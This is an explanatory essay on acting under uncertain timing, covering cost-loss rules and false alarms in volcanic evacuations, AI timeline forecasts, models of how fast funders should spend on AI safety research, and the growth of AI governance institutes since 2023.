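Suppose an evacuation costs *C* and would avert a loss of *L* if the volcano erupted. The town pays *C* whether or not the eruption comes. If people stay, the town loses *L* with probability *p*, which is an average loss of *pL*. Evacuating is the better choice when *pL* is greater than *C*, or:

*p* > *C* / *L*

If the evacuation costs $50 million and would avert a loss of $1 billion, the town should evacuate when the probability of an eruption exceeds 5%. At that threshold, 19 out of 20 evacuations are false alarms. The 20 evacuations cost $1 billion in total, which is what the one useful evacuation saves. Good policy therefore produces frequent false alarms whenever acting costs much less than the loss it would avert.

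| Cost as a share of the avoided loss | False alarms at the threshold | Chance that the first ten are all false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 in 100 | 90% |
| 5% | 19 in 20 | 60% |
| 20% | 4 in 5 | 11% |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 0.1% |

A town could follow the rule correctly and still evacuate ten times without a disaster following. Ten false alarms in a row would be strong evidence against a forecaster who gave a 50% chance each time, but very weak evidence against one who gave 5%.

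### Guadeloupe and Mammoth Lakes

On 8 July 1976, after a year of increasing earthquakes, steam explosions began at La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. Everyone involved knew that Mount Pelée, on nearby Martinique, had killed about 28,000 people in 1902. Claude Allègre, the head of the Paris institute that monitored the volcano, feared a similar eruption, partly because analysts had reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash. The institute's leading volcanologist, Haroun Tazieff, thought that steam was only blowing out old rock.

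The prefect, the French state's representative on the island, ordered about 73,000 people to leave on 15 August. Most stayed away for more than three months. No magma reached the surface, and nobody died. A later estimate put the cost at about 60% of the island's yearly GDP. With a life valued at 100 times yearly GDP per person, the evacuation was worth that cost if a disaster as deadly as Pelée's had at least about a 7% chance of happening. The evacuation was therefore defensible for anyone who believed the report of fresh glass, although the report turned out to be wrong.

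In November, an international panel judged the danger low, and people began to return in December. Allègre removed Tazieff from his post, and they quarrelled in public for years. Some businesses never went back to Basse-Terre, the island's capital. But France improved its volcano monitoring in the Caribbean afterwards, so the false alarm did not end support for preparation.

In 1982, the US Geological Survey caused a political fight in Mammoth Lakes, a California ski resort, by issuing a notice of potential volcanic hazard, the lowest of its three levels of warning. The town is beside the Long Valley caldera, a large volcanic depression whose floor had risen by about 25 centimetres after four earthquakes of around magnitude 6 in May 1980. Local officials learned of the notice from the *Los Angeles Times*.

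The US Geological Survey's 1982 notice of a possible eruption near Mammoth Lakes, California, didn't ask anyone to leave. The county's main precaution was to build a second road out of town, but the publicity cost the area more than the road did. House prices reportedly fell by about 40%, though a recession and a glut of new homes contributed. No eruption followed. Voters recalled county supervisors who had supported the road, and local businesses had the road's name changed from the Mammoth Escape Route to the Mammoth Scenic Loop. In 1983, the Survey replaced its three warning levels with a single formal warning, which left it without a mild one.

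### Nevado del Ruiz and Pinatubo

Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, became restless in November 1984. A steam explosion on 11 September 1985 sent a mudflow 27 kilometres down a valley. On 7 October, government geologists presented a map showing Armero, a town of about 29,000 people, in the path of future mudflows. Earlier ones had buried the same ground in 1595 and 1845. Some officials and business leaders called the map alarmist and worried about property values. National agencies, provincial governors and local committees shared responsibility, and none evacuated the town in time.

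On the night of 13 November, a fairly small eruption melted part of the ice, causing mudflows that reached Armero about two and a half hours later. They killed about 23,000 people, most of them in the town, although higher ground was within walking distance.

Keeping everyone out of Armero from the September explosion until the eruption would have cost about $180 million, assuming $100 per person per day. If the evacuation would have saved 20,000 lives, valued at $1 million each, it was worth ordering if the chance of a deadly eruption was at least 0.9%. Moving people uphill for a single night would have cost about $3 million. The volcanologist Barry Voight concluded in 1990 that the authorities delayed until it was too late because they were unwilling to pay for an early evacuation or risk a false alarm.

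Colombia set up a national disaster system in 1988. When the Nevado del Ruiz volcano showed signs of unrest again in 2023, the government asked about 2,500 families to leave, though many farmers stayed with their animals. No large eruption followed, and officials lowered the alert after about three months.

The disaster also led the United States to create the Volcano Disaster Assistance Program, which sent a team to the Philippines in 1991. Mount Pinatubo had been quiet for about 500 years until steam explosions began there on 2 April. Philippine and American scientists installed instruments, drew a hazard map and introduced an alert scale with five levels. Level 3 meant an eruption was possible within two weeks, and level 4 within 24 hours. If the volcano quietened, the scientists would wait before lowering the level, in case the lull was temporary.

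Philippine officials evacuated the surrounding villages in stages. On 10 June, American commanders moved about 14,500 people out of Clark Air Base. On 15 June, the volcano produced one of the largest eruptions of the twentieth century. By then, at $100 per person per day, the Clark evacuation would have cost about $7 million. The scientists estimated that their forecasts had saved at least 5,000 lives and $250 million in property. Several hundred people still died, some under roofs that collapsed beneath wet ash and others from disease in evacuation camps.

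The success at Pinatubo strengthened the case for the American programme and earned the scientists a lasting reputation. They were also lucky with the timing. If the volcano had gone quiet for three months after the evacuation, the decision to evacuate would have been just as good, but commanders and villagers might have remembered the evacuation much as people in Guadeloupe remembered theirs.

### Do people stop listening?

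The idea that false alarms make people ignore later warnings is often called the cry-wolf effect. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for it in South Carolina after Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in 1996, when officials ordered evacuations but the storms came ashore elsewhere. In their 1998 study, the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether residents left the next time. People relied on their own judgement of the storm as well as official advice.

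Research on tornadoes gives more reason to worry. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings in the 2000s were false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. The areas may have differed in other ways, and Simmons and Sutter counted deaths instead of observing how people responded. But a 2015 survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to take shelter.

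In an experiment published the same year, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide whether to treat roads against ice. More false alarms somewhat reduced their trust and compliance, but telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions. The survey after Japan's first Nankai Trough advisory had similarly mixed results.

A modest cry-wolf effect would justify only a modest change in policy. If each false alarm made the next useful evacuation 2% less effective, it would cost another $20 million in the earlier example. The town should then evacuate at a probability of about 7% instead of 5%. If each false alarm made the next useful evacuation 10% less effective, the threshold would be about 14%, and about six in seven evacuations ordered at that threshold would be false alarms. These calculations ignore the trust that officials lose when they fail to warn people of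 a real eruption, and including it would lower the threshold.

None of these studies covers long volcanic evacuations. People may forgive a false alarm more easily after an hour in a cellar than after three months in a school gymnasium.

### Alert levels at Campi Flegrei

Graded alert levels reduce the cost of false alarms by letting officials begin early with precautions that are inexpensive relative to the losses they would prevent. Moving hospital patients, for example, might cost $5 million and avert a loss of $250 million. That makes it worthwhile once the probability of disaster reaches 2%, well below the probability that would justify evacuating the whole town.

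Italy uses this approach at Campi Flegrei, a caldera on the western edge of Naples that last erupted in 1538. The alert levels rise from green through yellow and orange to red. *What to know*, a public guide from Protezione Civile, Italy's civil protection department, explains that the department declares the alert level together with the Campania region, on scientific advice. The prime minister declares the two later operational phases. In the first, the authorities move hospital patients, prisoners, farm animals and important works of art. In the second, about 500,000 people have to leave the red zone within 72 hours, and they can't return until the authorities allow it, even if no eruption follows.

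The ground at Campi Flegrei rose by more than three metres in total during crises in 1969–72 and 1982–84. Residents had to leave the historic centre of Pozzuoli, a coastal town within the caldera, but neither crisis ended in an eruption. The current uplift began in 2005, and the alert level has been yellow since 2012.

Evacuating the red zone for that long would have been far too expensive. At €100 per person per day, it would have cost about €18 billion a year, or some €255 billion by now. A month's evacuation would cost €1.5 billion. If it saved 50,000 lives, valued at €3 million each, it would be worthwhile at a probability of 1% or more. Whether the cost-loss rule favours evacuation therefore depends heavily on how long people must stay away, which officials cannot know in advance when a warning has no date.

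In November 2023, Italy's civil protection minister said the government's scientific advisers wanted the country to be ready for a quick rise in the Campi Flegrei alert level above yellow, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Campi Flegrei, Musumeci*. Cronache della Campania's *Campi Flegrei, the alert remains yellow* (2024) reports that the advisers met again in March 2024 and the level stayed at yellow.

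When an alert level stays the same for 14 years, residents learn little from it about what has changed. Italy revised the scale in October 2025, splitting yellow and orange into two phases each. The new table, in Protezione Civile's *Aggiornamento dei livelli di allerta per lo stato di attività del vulcano* (2025), also covers the probability of an eruption and how long each state is likely to last. Officials can now go straight to red from any level, because unrest may not build up gradually.

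The greatest recent damage came from an earthquake. On 31 July 2026, a magnitude 4.7 shock struck Pozzuoli, and the volcanic alert stayed yellow, according to il Giornale's *Che cos'è il bradisismo dei Campi Flegrei* (2026). The alert scale applies only to eruptions, so it didn't fail here. Italy's separate plan for the earthquakes and ground movement has no alert levels because scientists can't predict these events well enough.

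Thousands of people lost the use of their homes. A decree providing €1 billion over ten years came into force on 12 November, more than three months later (Il Post, *Cosa prevede il piano di aiuti per i Campi Flegrei*, 2026). It pays for repairs and for making buildings safer in future earthquakes, but most of the money comes from existing funds. The work had long been necessary, but fourteen years of yellow alert had not been enough to get it done.

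The evidence on the eruption risk at Campi Flegrei is mixed. Italian and Swiss researchers concluded that current conditions could not trigger an eruption, according to Cronache della Campania's *Campi Flegrei, the INGV study* (2026). On 25 November, the director of the observatory that monitors the volcano told a parliamentary committee that the ground had risen further than in 1982–84, according to Zazoom's *Campi Flegrei l' Osservatorio Vesuviano alla Camera* (2026). Osservatorio Vesuviano's *Campi Flegrei Bollettino Settimanale* (2026), the observatory's 1 December bulletin, reports uplift of about 10 millimetres a month and 102 earthquakes in a week, with no sign of a significant change in the short term.

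### Why asteroids get more money

Very large eruptions attract far less money than asteroids, although the chance of one this century is about 1 in 6. Governments and global agencies spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on defence against asteroids. Cassidy and Mani (2022), in *Huge volcanic eruptions*, argued that governments should correct this imbalance. ScienceAlert quoted them as writing that such eruptions are "hundreds of times more likely" over the next century than asteroid and comet impacts combined. Their own summary, *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions*, says there is no coordinated action or large-scale investment to reduce the global effects of large eruptions.

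False alarms may explain part of the difference. In February 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a chance of up to 3.1% of hitting Earth in 2032. Within about a week, better measurements of its orbit had reduced the chance almost to zero, before anyone had to evacuate a city or build a spacecraft. Volcanologists can't clear up an alarm this quickly for a restless caldera, where more data may leave the odds of an eruption nearly unchanged for decades.

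How much to spend on volcanoes depends on how much loss the next dollar would avert, which can't be worked out from the relative probabilities alone. Cassidy and Mani's comparison also doesn't show that asteroids get too much money. Unlike a telescope survey, protecting the world's food supply from a volcanic winter isn't a well-defined purchase. Monitoring more volcanoes is easier to justify, because a volcano without instruments can erupt with no alarm at all.

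### AI forecasts that name a year

A forecast that transformative AI will arrive in a particular year can also become a false alarm. In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord warns that forecasters may give a year as their median, but most people treat it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". Ord expects some complaints in 2027, because many people heard of the scenario *AI 2027* and the media often reported it as a precise prediction. *AI 2027* was meant to illustrate how AI might develop if it arrived early. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had once been 2027, but it was already later by the time the scenario was being written.

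Kokotajlo now publishes probability distributions for several levels of AI. Other forecasters also give ranges, define the event more carefully and update their estimates in public. Ord goes further and suggests telling policymakers that nobody knows the date, which could be next year or six presidential terms away. However, headlines still have room for only one year, and the scenario's title itself contains a year.

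When a forecast event doesn't happen, a forecaster should lose more trust the higher the probability they gave it. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance that AI would match top human experts by 2028. Suppose a sceptic gave 5%, and a minister trusted them equally. If no such AI arrived by then, the minister's confidence in Kokotajlo's forecast should fall only from 50% to about 43%.

The forecasts of November 2026 risk a greater loss of confidence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If it didn't, and the sceptic had again said 5%, the minister's confidence in the forecasters should fall to between 27% and 41%. That drop would be fair because their forecast was bolder, but the minister still wouldn't know whether such AI was coming in 2029.

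There seems to be no direct evidence that missed dates have reduced support for preparing for AI. The year that worries Ord has not begun, and AI has surprised forecasters more often by arriving early than by arriving late. The history of AI research offers a weak parallel. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. The British government cut funding for AI research after a 1973 report found that the field had not delivered on its promises. But that funding was for building AI, and the report criticised the field's results as well as its predictions.

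Support for preparation can survive when a predicted event fails to arrive, as it did for the instruments at Parkfield and the building work in Shizuoka. But Ord worries that if transformative AI has still not arrived by 2035, people who warned about it may have lost much of their influence just before they need it. He therefore advises them to be less willing to say things now that would discredit them if AI takes longer.

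## How does an unknown arrival date affect spending on AI safety research?

Safety research is technical work on making advanced AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. Its funders have to decide how much to spend this year and how much to save. Saved money earns interest, and in a few years funders may know much better which research is worth funding. But the savings are useless for safety research if transformative AI arrives before they are spent.

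Suppose a foundation can spend $100 million on safety research now or invest it for five years at 5% interest and have $128 million. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives in the meantime, the foundation can expect to have about $102 million to spend in time, so waiting is slightly better. If the chance is 50%, the figure is $64 million. On this simple view, saving makes sense only if the interest rate is higher than the hazard rate.

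A small field can't make good use of a sudden, large increase in funding, so it is better to spread spending over many years. Early research also trains people and shows later researchers where to look, which favours spending now. But research on today's systems may be obsolete by the time transformative AI arrives.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer tried to weigh these factors in a model published in October 2022 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. In the model, a single funder controls all the money committed to reducing risks from AI, then about $4 billion, and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

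Each year the funder spends *x* on research and *y* on influence, which means having a say in how companies and governments develop AI. The remaining money, *M*, earns interest at a rate *r*, so its yearly change is:

*M*′ = *rM* − *x* − *y*

With Cook's best guesses for the inputs, the stock of research, *R*, changes by:

*R*′ = *x*⁰·³ − 0.03*R*

The power of 0.3 produces diminishing returns, so a funder who doubles research spending in one year gets only 23% more research that year. The other term is depreciation, with 3% of the stock becoming useless each year. Influence follows a similar equation, but with steeper diminishing returns and depreciation of about a quarter each year. Competition also makes influence more expensive, and Cook guessed that a unit could eventually cost 50 times what it did in 2015.

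Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, *S*. The chance of success if AGI arrives is an S-shaped function of that level:

*Q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

The chance is 50% at *S*₀, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. Extra research hardly helps far below *S*₀. Near *S*₀, a little more makes a large difference, and above it the gains shrink again.

The last step deals with the unknown date. For each future year, Cook and Corlouer multiply the chance that AGI arrives in that year, *p*(*t*), by the chance of success with the preparation in place by then. They discount the result by 2% a year, mainly for other catastrophes that could make the work pointless, and add up all the years:

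*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) *Q*(*t*) exp(−0.02*t*) d*t*

Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, when the chance of success would be 20%, or in 2050, when it would be 60%. Before discounting, a spending schedule's score is the average of the two, 40%. Spending faster raises the 20% but may lower the 60%, and the best schedule has the highest score.

### How fast the funder should have spent

The best spending rate depended heavily on when AGI was likely to arrive and how hard it would be to make safe. The table gives the average share of its money the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived immediately. Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places for two of the hard cases.

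| Median arrival of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

A harder safety problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close, but for more saving if AGI is decades away, because small sums would achieve little.

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year of the money they meant for AI. The estimate was rough because Cook and Corlouer had to guess how much of each foundation's fortune that was. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, had spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, and Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of its $17.8 billion would go to the field.

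Better timing of spending would have helped, but not enormously. With a median arrival date of 2040 and a problem of medium difficulty, the best spending schedule scored 15% higher than spending a constant 4% a year. Having 50% more money raised the score by 22%.

A late warning raised the score more than either. If funders learned that AGI was six months away and could spend 10% of their money in that time, the score rose by 36%. If they had a year's warning and could spend 20%, it rose by 56%. Both figures assume that the warning is correct and that everyone believes it.

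### Trammell's criticisms and a lower estimate

The economist Philip Trammell, who had built models of when patient philanthropists should give, thought the approach was largely right for someone who controls the whole budget. A funder who controls only part of it also has to predict how other funders will respond. If one foundation spends heavily this year, others may save instead, and total spending may hardly change. Cook replied that most funders of this work had the same goal, so treating them as one was probably close enough.

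Trammell also found mistakes that he thought made the numerical results unreliable. For example, the value of spending after a warning depended on the unit of money. The model raises research spending to the power of 0.3 before a warning and 0.05 afterwards. At $400 million a year, spending after a warning is therefore 22% as productive as spending before it if money is counted in millions, but 26% more productive if it is counted in billions. Cook pointed out that the main results left out spending after a warning. Trammell's objection therefore does not affect the range of 5% to 35%, but it makes the gains of 36% and 56% doubtful.

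Cook's inputs, about 40 in all, were also guesses, and Cook admitted to spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". In November 2022, Cook ran the model again with random values for nearly all of them. The best constant spending rate was then only 4% to 6% a year, or about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. That was still more than funders were spending, but the gap was much smaller.

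*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety* used an earlier, simpler model and found even lower spending rates. Spending peaked at about 3% a year with a median AGI date of 2050, and at 5% even if the median was ten years away. Much of the difference is probably because the funder in the simpler model can still do good with leftover money after AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer's funder has no other use for the money, so it has little reason to hold any back when AGI is close.

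Saved money can also disappear. More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted as available for effective altruism, the movement that paid for most of this work, belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within three weeks of publication. For a funder, a 5% yearly chance of losing the savings has the same effect as adding five percentage points to the hazard rate.

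### Does a better forecast change the budget?

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the same model to estimate the value of better forecasts. The funder is unsure whether to believe a forecast with a median of 2027 or one with a median of 2039. Changing the weight on either by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference to the score, because spending slightly faster or slower than the best schedule lowers the score very little.

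Large mistakes about timing lowered the score more than small ones. A funder who was nearly certain of the later forecast, and then became convinced of the earlier one, could raise the score by 35% to 40% by changing the schedule. A funder who made the opposite switch could raise it by about 20%. Ruling out early arrival can therefore do much more harm than putting its chance at 40% when it is really 45%.

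Better forecasts would not have changed the direction of the advice in 2022 either, because even the 2039 forecast implied that funders should spend faster than they were.

### Planning for 2027, 2035 or 2045

A funder also has to decide which arrival dates to prepare for, because different projects help at different dates. In the Forethought research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill compare three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

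The usual argument for concentrating on a 2027 arrival is that few people are preparing for it and that it would be more dangerous than a later one. But a later arrival would also give the field time to grow. If its funding and staff grew by 15% a year, they would triple between 2027 and 2035.

Taylor and MacAskill add that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world would otherwise turn out well. They each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover by multiplying the chances of avoiding various other disasters. Both gave their highest estimate for AI arriving in 2035, with Taylor's 29% higher than for 2027 and MacAskill's 54% higher. If AI arrived in 2027, they worried most about a handful of people seizing power during a very fast transition, and if it arrived in 2045, they worried about authoritarian governments, especially China's, having more control over it.

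Concentrating on 2027 therefore makes sense only if a person could reduce the risk of takeover by about 30% to 50% more in that scenario. Taylor and MacAskill think this is plausible for experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately. They think it is less likely for funders, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend effectively by the end of 2027, so funders have more reason to focus on dates closer to 2035.

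The numbers only weakly support this conclusion, because Taylor and MacAskill say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day. The argument about how quickly a field can absorb money is stronger, and it doesn't depend on judging how good the future will be.

They also leave out how likely each date is. If a funder thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, money for 2035 has to do more than twice as much good to be the better choice. The forecasts of November 2026 therefore strengthen the case for 2027, even if everything in the January note is right.

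### Who prepares too little for what

In the essay for Forethought, published two months later, Toby Ord argues that governments, academics and civil society do too little to hedge against early arrival. He thinks specialists in AI risk may have the opposite problem, betting on early arrival instead of just hedging against it, but he isn't sure because nobody knows what the whole field is working on.

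Ord's main example is writing a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to having an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern. A project that is several times better than the alternatives is still much better after a 20% cut. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field, completing a PhD and training students. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

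Ord once made the mistake he describes. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, came out in 2020, he thought there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

The estimate that a five-year project would keep 80% of its value depends on Ord's median date of 2038 for transformative AI. With the median of 2030 that Daniel Kokotajlo gave in early 2026, the project would keep less than half of its value. Under the forecasts published in November, it might keep much less.

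In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about specialists. Jurkovic puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 and complains that most people in non-technical safety work are pursuing plans that won't produce results within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic wants them to press AI companies and legislators for a slowdown or pause instead.

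Ord and Jurkovic disagree mainly about when transformative AI will arrive. They also disagree about what specialists are working on now, but counting the projects and estimating how long each will take to produce useful results could settle that question.

Funders who don't know when transformative AI will arrive may be tempted to do the urgent work now and leave the slow work for later. This works for research that a team could start at any time, but not for work that has to happen in sequence, such as training a student who will one day run a laboratory. If funders postpone such work every year because AI may be two years away, it will still not have begun if AI arrives in ten.

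### Saving money for AI researchers

AI systems that can do safety research may give funders a new reason to save. Hiring people is slow, and the best researchers are scarce. Once an AI system can do a job, a funder could pay for as many equally skilled copies as its budget allows. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast with MacAskill and Taylor, discusses the case for spending philanthropic money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI.

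Cook and Corlouer's model assumes that money would buy very little research after a late warning, because only a few people inside the leading company would have the knowledge and access to help. In the model, doubling spending at that stage produced less than 4% more research. With AI researchers for hire, that assumption would no longer hold, and the return could be far higher.

Suppose a foundation could hold back $100 million for two years at 5% interest, then buy AI labour that does three times as much useful research per dollar. Waiting would be better if the foundation had more than about a 30% chance of being able to spend the money well at that point. To do so, it would need AI systems that are capable and trustworthy enough to do the research, a company willing to sell access rather than use the computing power itself, and enough time before more dangerous systems arrive. Taylor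 and MacAskill expect that time to be shorter if AI comes early, so saving for it is partly a bet that AI will come later.

Money for AI labour would also be useless without people who know what to ask for and can check the results. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) argues in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Funders who want to buy a lot of AI labour later therefore have a reason to build up research groups now.

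Waiting to learn which research works may have little value either. Gan compared simple rules for dividing a company's computing power and found that a company loses little by committing a share to safety before knowing how well the research will work, except when safety research also makes AI more capable. This result comes from a model, but it suggests that uncertainty about methods is a poor reason to delay safety research.

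### Spending in 2026

Philanthropic spending has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. These are promises, and some cover several years, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group.

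The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide to the main donors from July 2026, gives estimates for the others.

| Funder | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in 2026 | Commitments, some for several years |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $350 million in 2026 | Money it directs for other donors, estimated by doubling the first half of the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 million by July 2026 | Grants so far; its AI programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and effects on young people |
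| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million in 2026 | Planned giving, including some to other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million in 2026 | Planned grants, mostly for reducing extinction risk from AI |

The total is about $1.6 billion, but it includes some work that is not safety research and may count some money twice, because some funders give to organisations that make their own grants. According to the bulletin, the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for years. AI's recent prominence has not yet brought in many new large donors.

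Government spending is harder to add up because the figures are often multi-year budgets that also pay for testing and policy advice. Britain announced £100 million for the forerunner of its AI Security Institute in 2023, and Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its own institute in 2024. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government spending overtook philanthropy around 2023, though Coefficient Giving's growth since then may have reversed that. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups.

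AI companies don't publish comparable figures for their own safety research, which is probably the largest gap in the data. Gan only assumes that a company devotes 5% of its computing power to safety. Grant records also miss a lot. *A genealogy of AI safety* found only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, although the subject attracts far more scientific attention than one would expect from that sum. Companies' own research teams probably account for much of the difference.

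Even with generous allowances for these gaps, spending on AI development is far larger. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing power for research and development, around 30 times what Coefficient Giving committed to safety that year. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested well over $300 billion of capital in 2025, mostly in data centres and equipment. Some of that capacity serves ordinary customers, but $1.6 billion of safety spending would be only about half of 1% of the total, and about the same share of the yearly sum that Charles Jones proposed for the United States.

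Much more money may be coming. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). His projection covers all causes and depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which Anthropic has since done. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the two companies' share sales to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

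This makes Trammell's point about other funders more important. If tens of billions of dollars will be available in two years, a foundation has less reason to save its own money until then. Coefficient Giving cites this as a reason for expanding now, so that organisations are ready to use the new funds well.

But donors can't be sure of that money, because it depends on the price of AI shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted got an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. A crash would probably mean that AI was progressing more slowly, so safety research would be less urgent when donors had less to spend on it. By the same reasoning, AI shares should be worth most when the need is greatest, which makes them a sensible investment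 for a funder worried about early arrival.

### Dates, rivals and scarce researchers

Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive partly explains the history of AI safety spending. By one estimate, the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017, when most experts expected AGI to be decades away. Coefficient Giving says shorter timelines are one reason it is now spending faster. But donors have also grown richer and AI has become far more impressive, so shorter timelines can't explain all of the growth.

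A shortage of people also limits AI safety research. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It recently took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve a $10 million grant for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Mathematicians who are new to the subject will still need time to learn it.

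Suppose everyone knew that transformative AI would arrive in January 2035. Funders could plan their spending backwards from that date, and students could start doctorates knowing they would finish in time. That would ease the shortage of researchers, which comes partly from years of doubt about whether long training was worthwhile.

Knowing the date would change AI companies' spending much less. A company that moves computing power into safety research has to take it from its customers or the work that keeps it ahead of its rivals, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer system. In Gan's model, a regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. Without such limits, companies that knew the date would still have the same reason to underspend, and if the date were only two years away, they might race even harder.

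## How does an unknown arrival date affect the building of AI governance capacity?

The regulator in Gan's model already has the staff and legal powers to limit what an AI company does, but real governments have had to build theirs from almost nothing. When the investor Ian Hogarth took charge of Britain's new AI taskforce in June 2023, the department responsible employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI (the most capable models).

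Governance capacity is the staff, expertise, legal powers and plans that governments and companies can use to oversee AI and respond to a crisis. It takes time to build and declines quickly, because staff leave for companies that pay far more and the tests they use go out of date. Sarma and colleagues point out that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release.

Suppose a government sets up a testing team whose usefulness would fall by about half each year without new staff and new tests. With a hazard rate of 10% and a discount rate of 3%, the team is worth 16% of the loss it would avert if the event came today, according to the earlier formula. If the government pays for enough upkeep to prevent the decline, the team is worth 77%, before subtracting the cost of that upkeep. Most of the value of such a team comes from maintaining it, so one-time funding achieves little.

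### Three public bodies since 2023

The British government announced its £100 million taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, so dealing with uncertain timing was part of its purpose from the start. The government promised to keep funding the institute at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided it still needed the money.

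The institute had about 30 technical staff by May 2024, when it published its first results from testing models. By 2025 it had more than 100, and a budget of around £66 million a year. It had no legal power to demand access to unreleased models and relied on companies' consent. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus more on crime and national security.

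The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the week of the Bletchley summit. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. President Biden asked for several times as much for 2025, but Congress passed a stopgap law that kept most federal spending near its earlier level. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mandate was to serve as industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, help develop voluntary standards, and assess foreign AI systems.

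The European Union set up its AI Office in early 2024 to help enforce the AI Act. The office began with about €46.5 million from existing budgets and a plan for 140 staff, and had about 125 in 2025. It has the strongest legal powers of the three bodies, since it can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the Act delayed the power to fine them until 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' obligations began.

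### No quiet years yet

Public attention helped to create these bodies. Britain announced its taskforce five months after ChatGPT came out, and the British and American institutes both date from the week of a summit. After that, the British institute grew fairly steadily, the American one started small and stayed small, and the European office grew to meet the deadlines in a law. Their funding did not surge and fall back as pandemic funding did around the West African Ebola epidemic.

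Later summits seem to have affected the names and aims of AI institutes more than their budgets. Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name three days after the Paris summit of February 2025, where governments had talked more about investment. In the United States, the institute's mandate changed after an election.

It is too early to say AI has escaped the cycle of panic and neglect. Neglect sets in during quiet years, and AI has not had one since these bodies opened. Three institutions over three years are also a very small sample. The British funding promise to the end of the decade offers some protection, but a government that wanted to save money could decide the institute no longer needed so much.

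### Policies that depend on the date

An official who doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive can still find out which decisions depend on the date, and Sarma and colleagues sort policies this way. They start from a common argument for preparing early: if transformative AI came in the early 2030s and governments were unprepared, the harm could be severe, whereas if they prepared and it came in 2050, they would only have paid for testing and expertise sooner than necessary.

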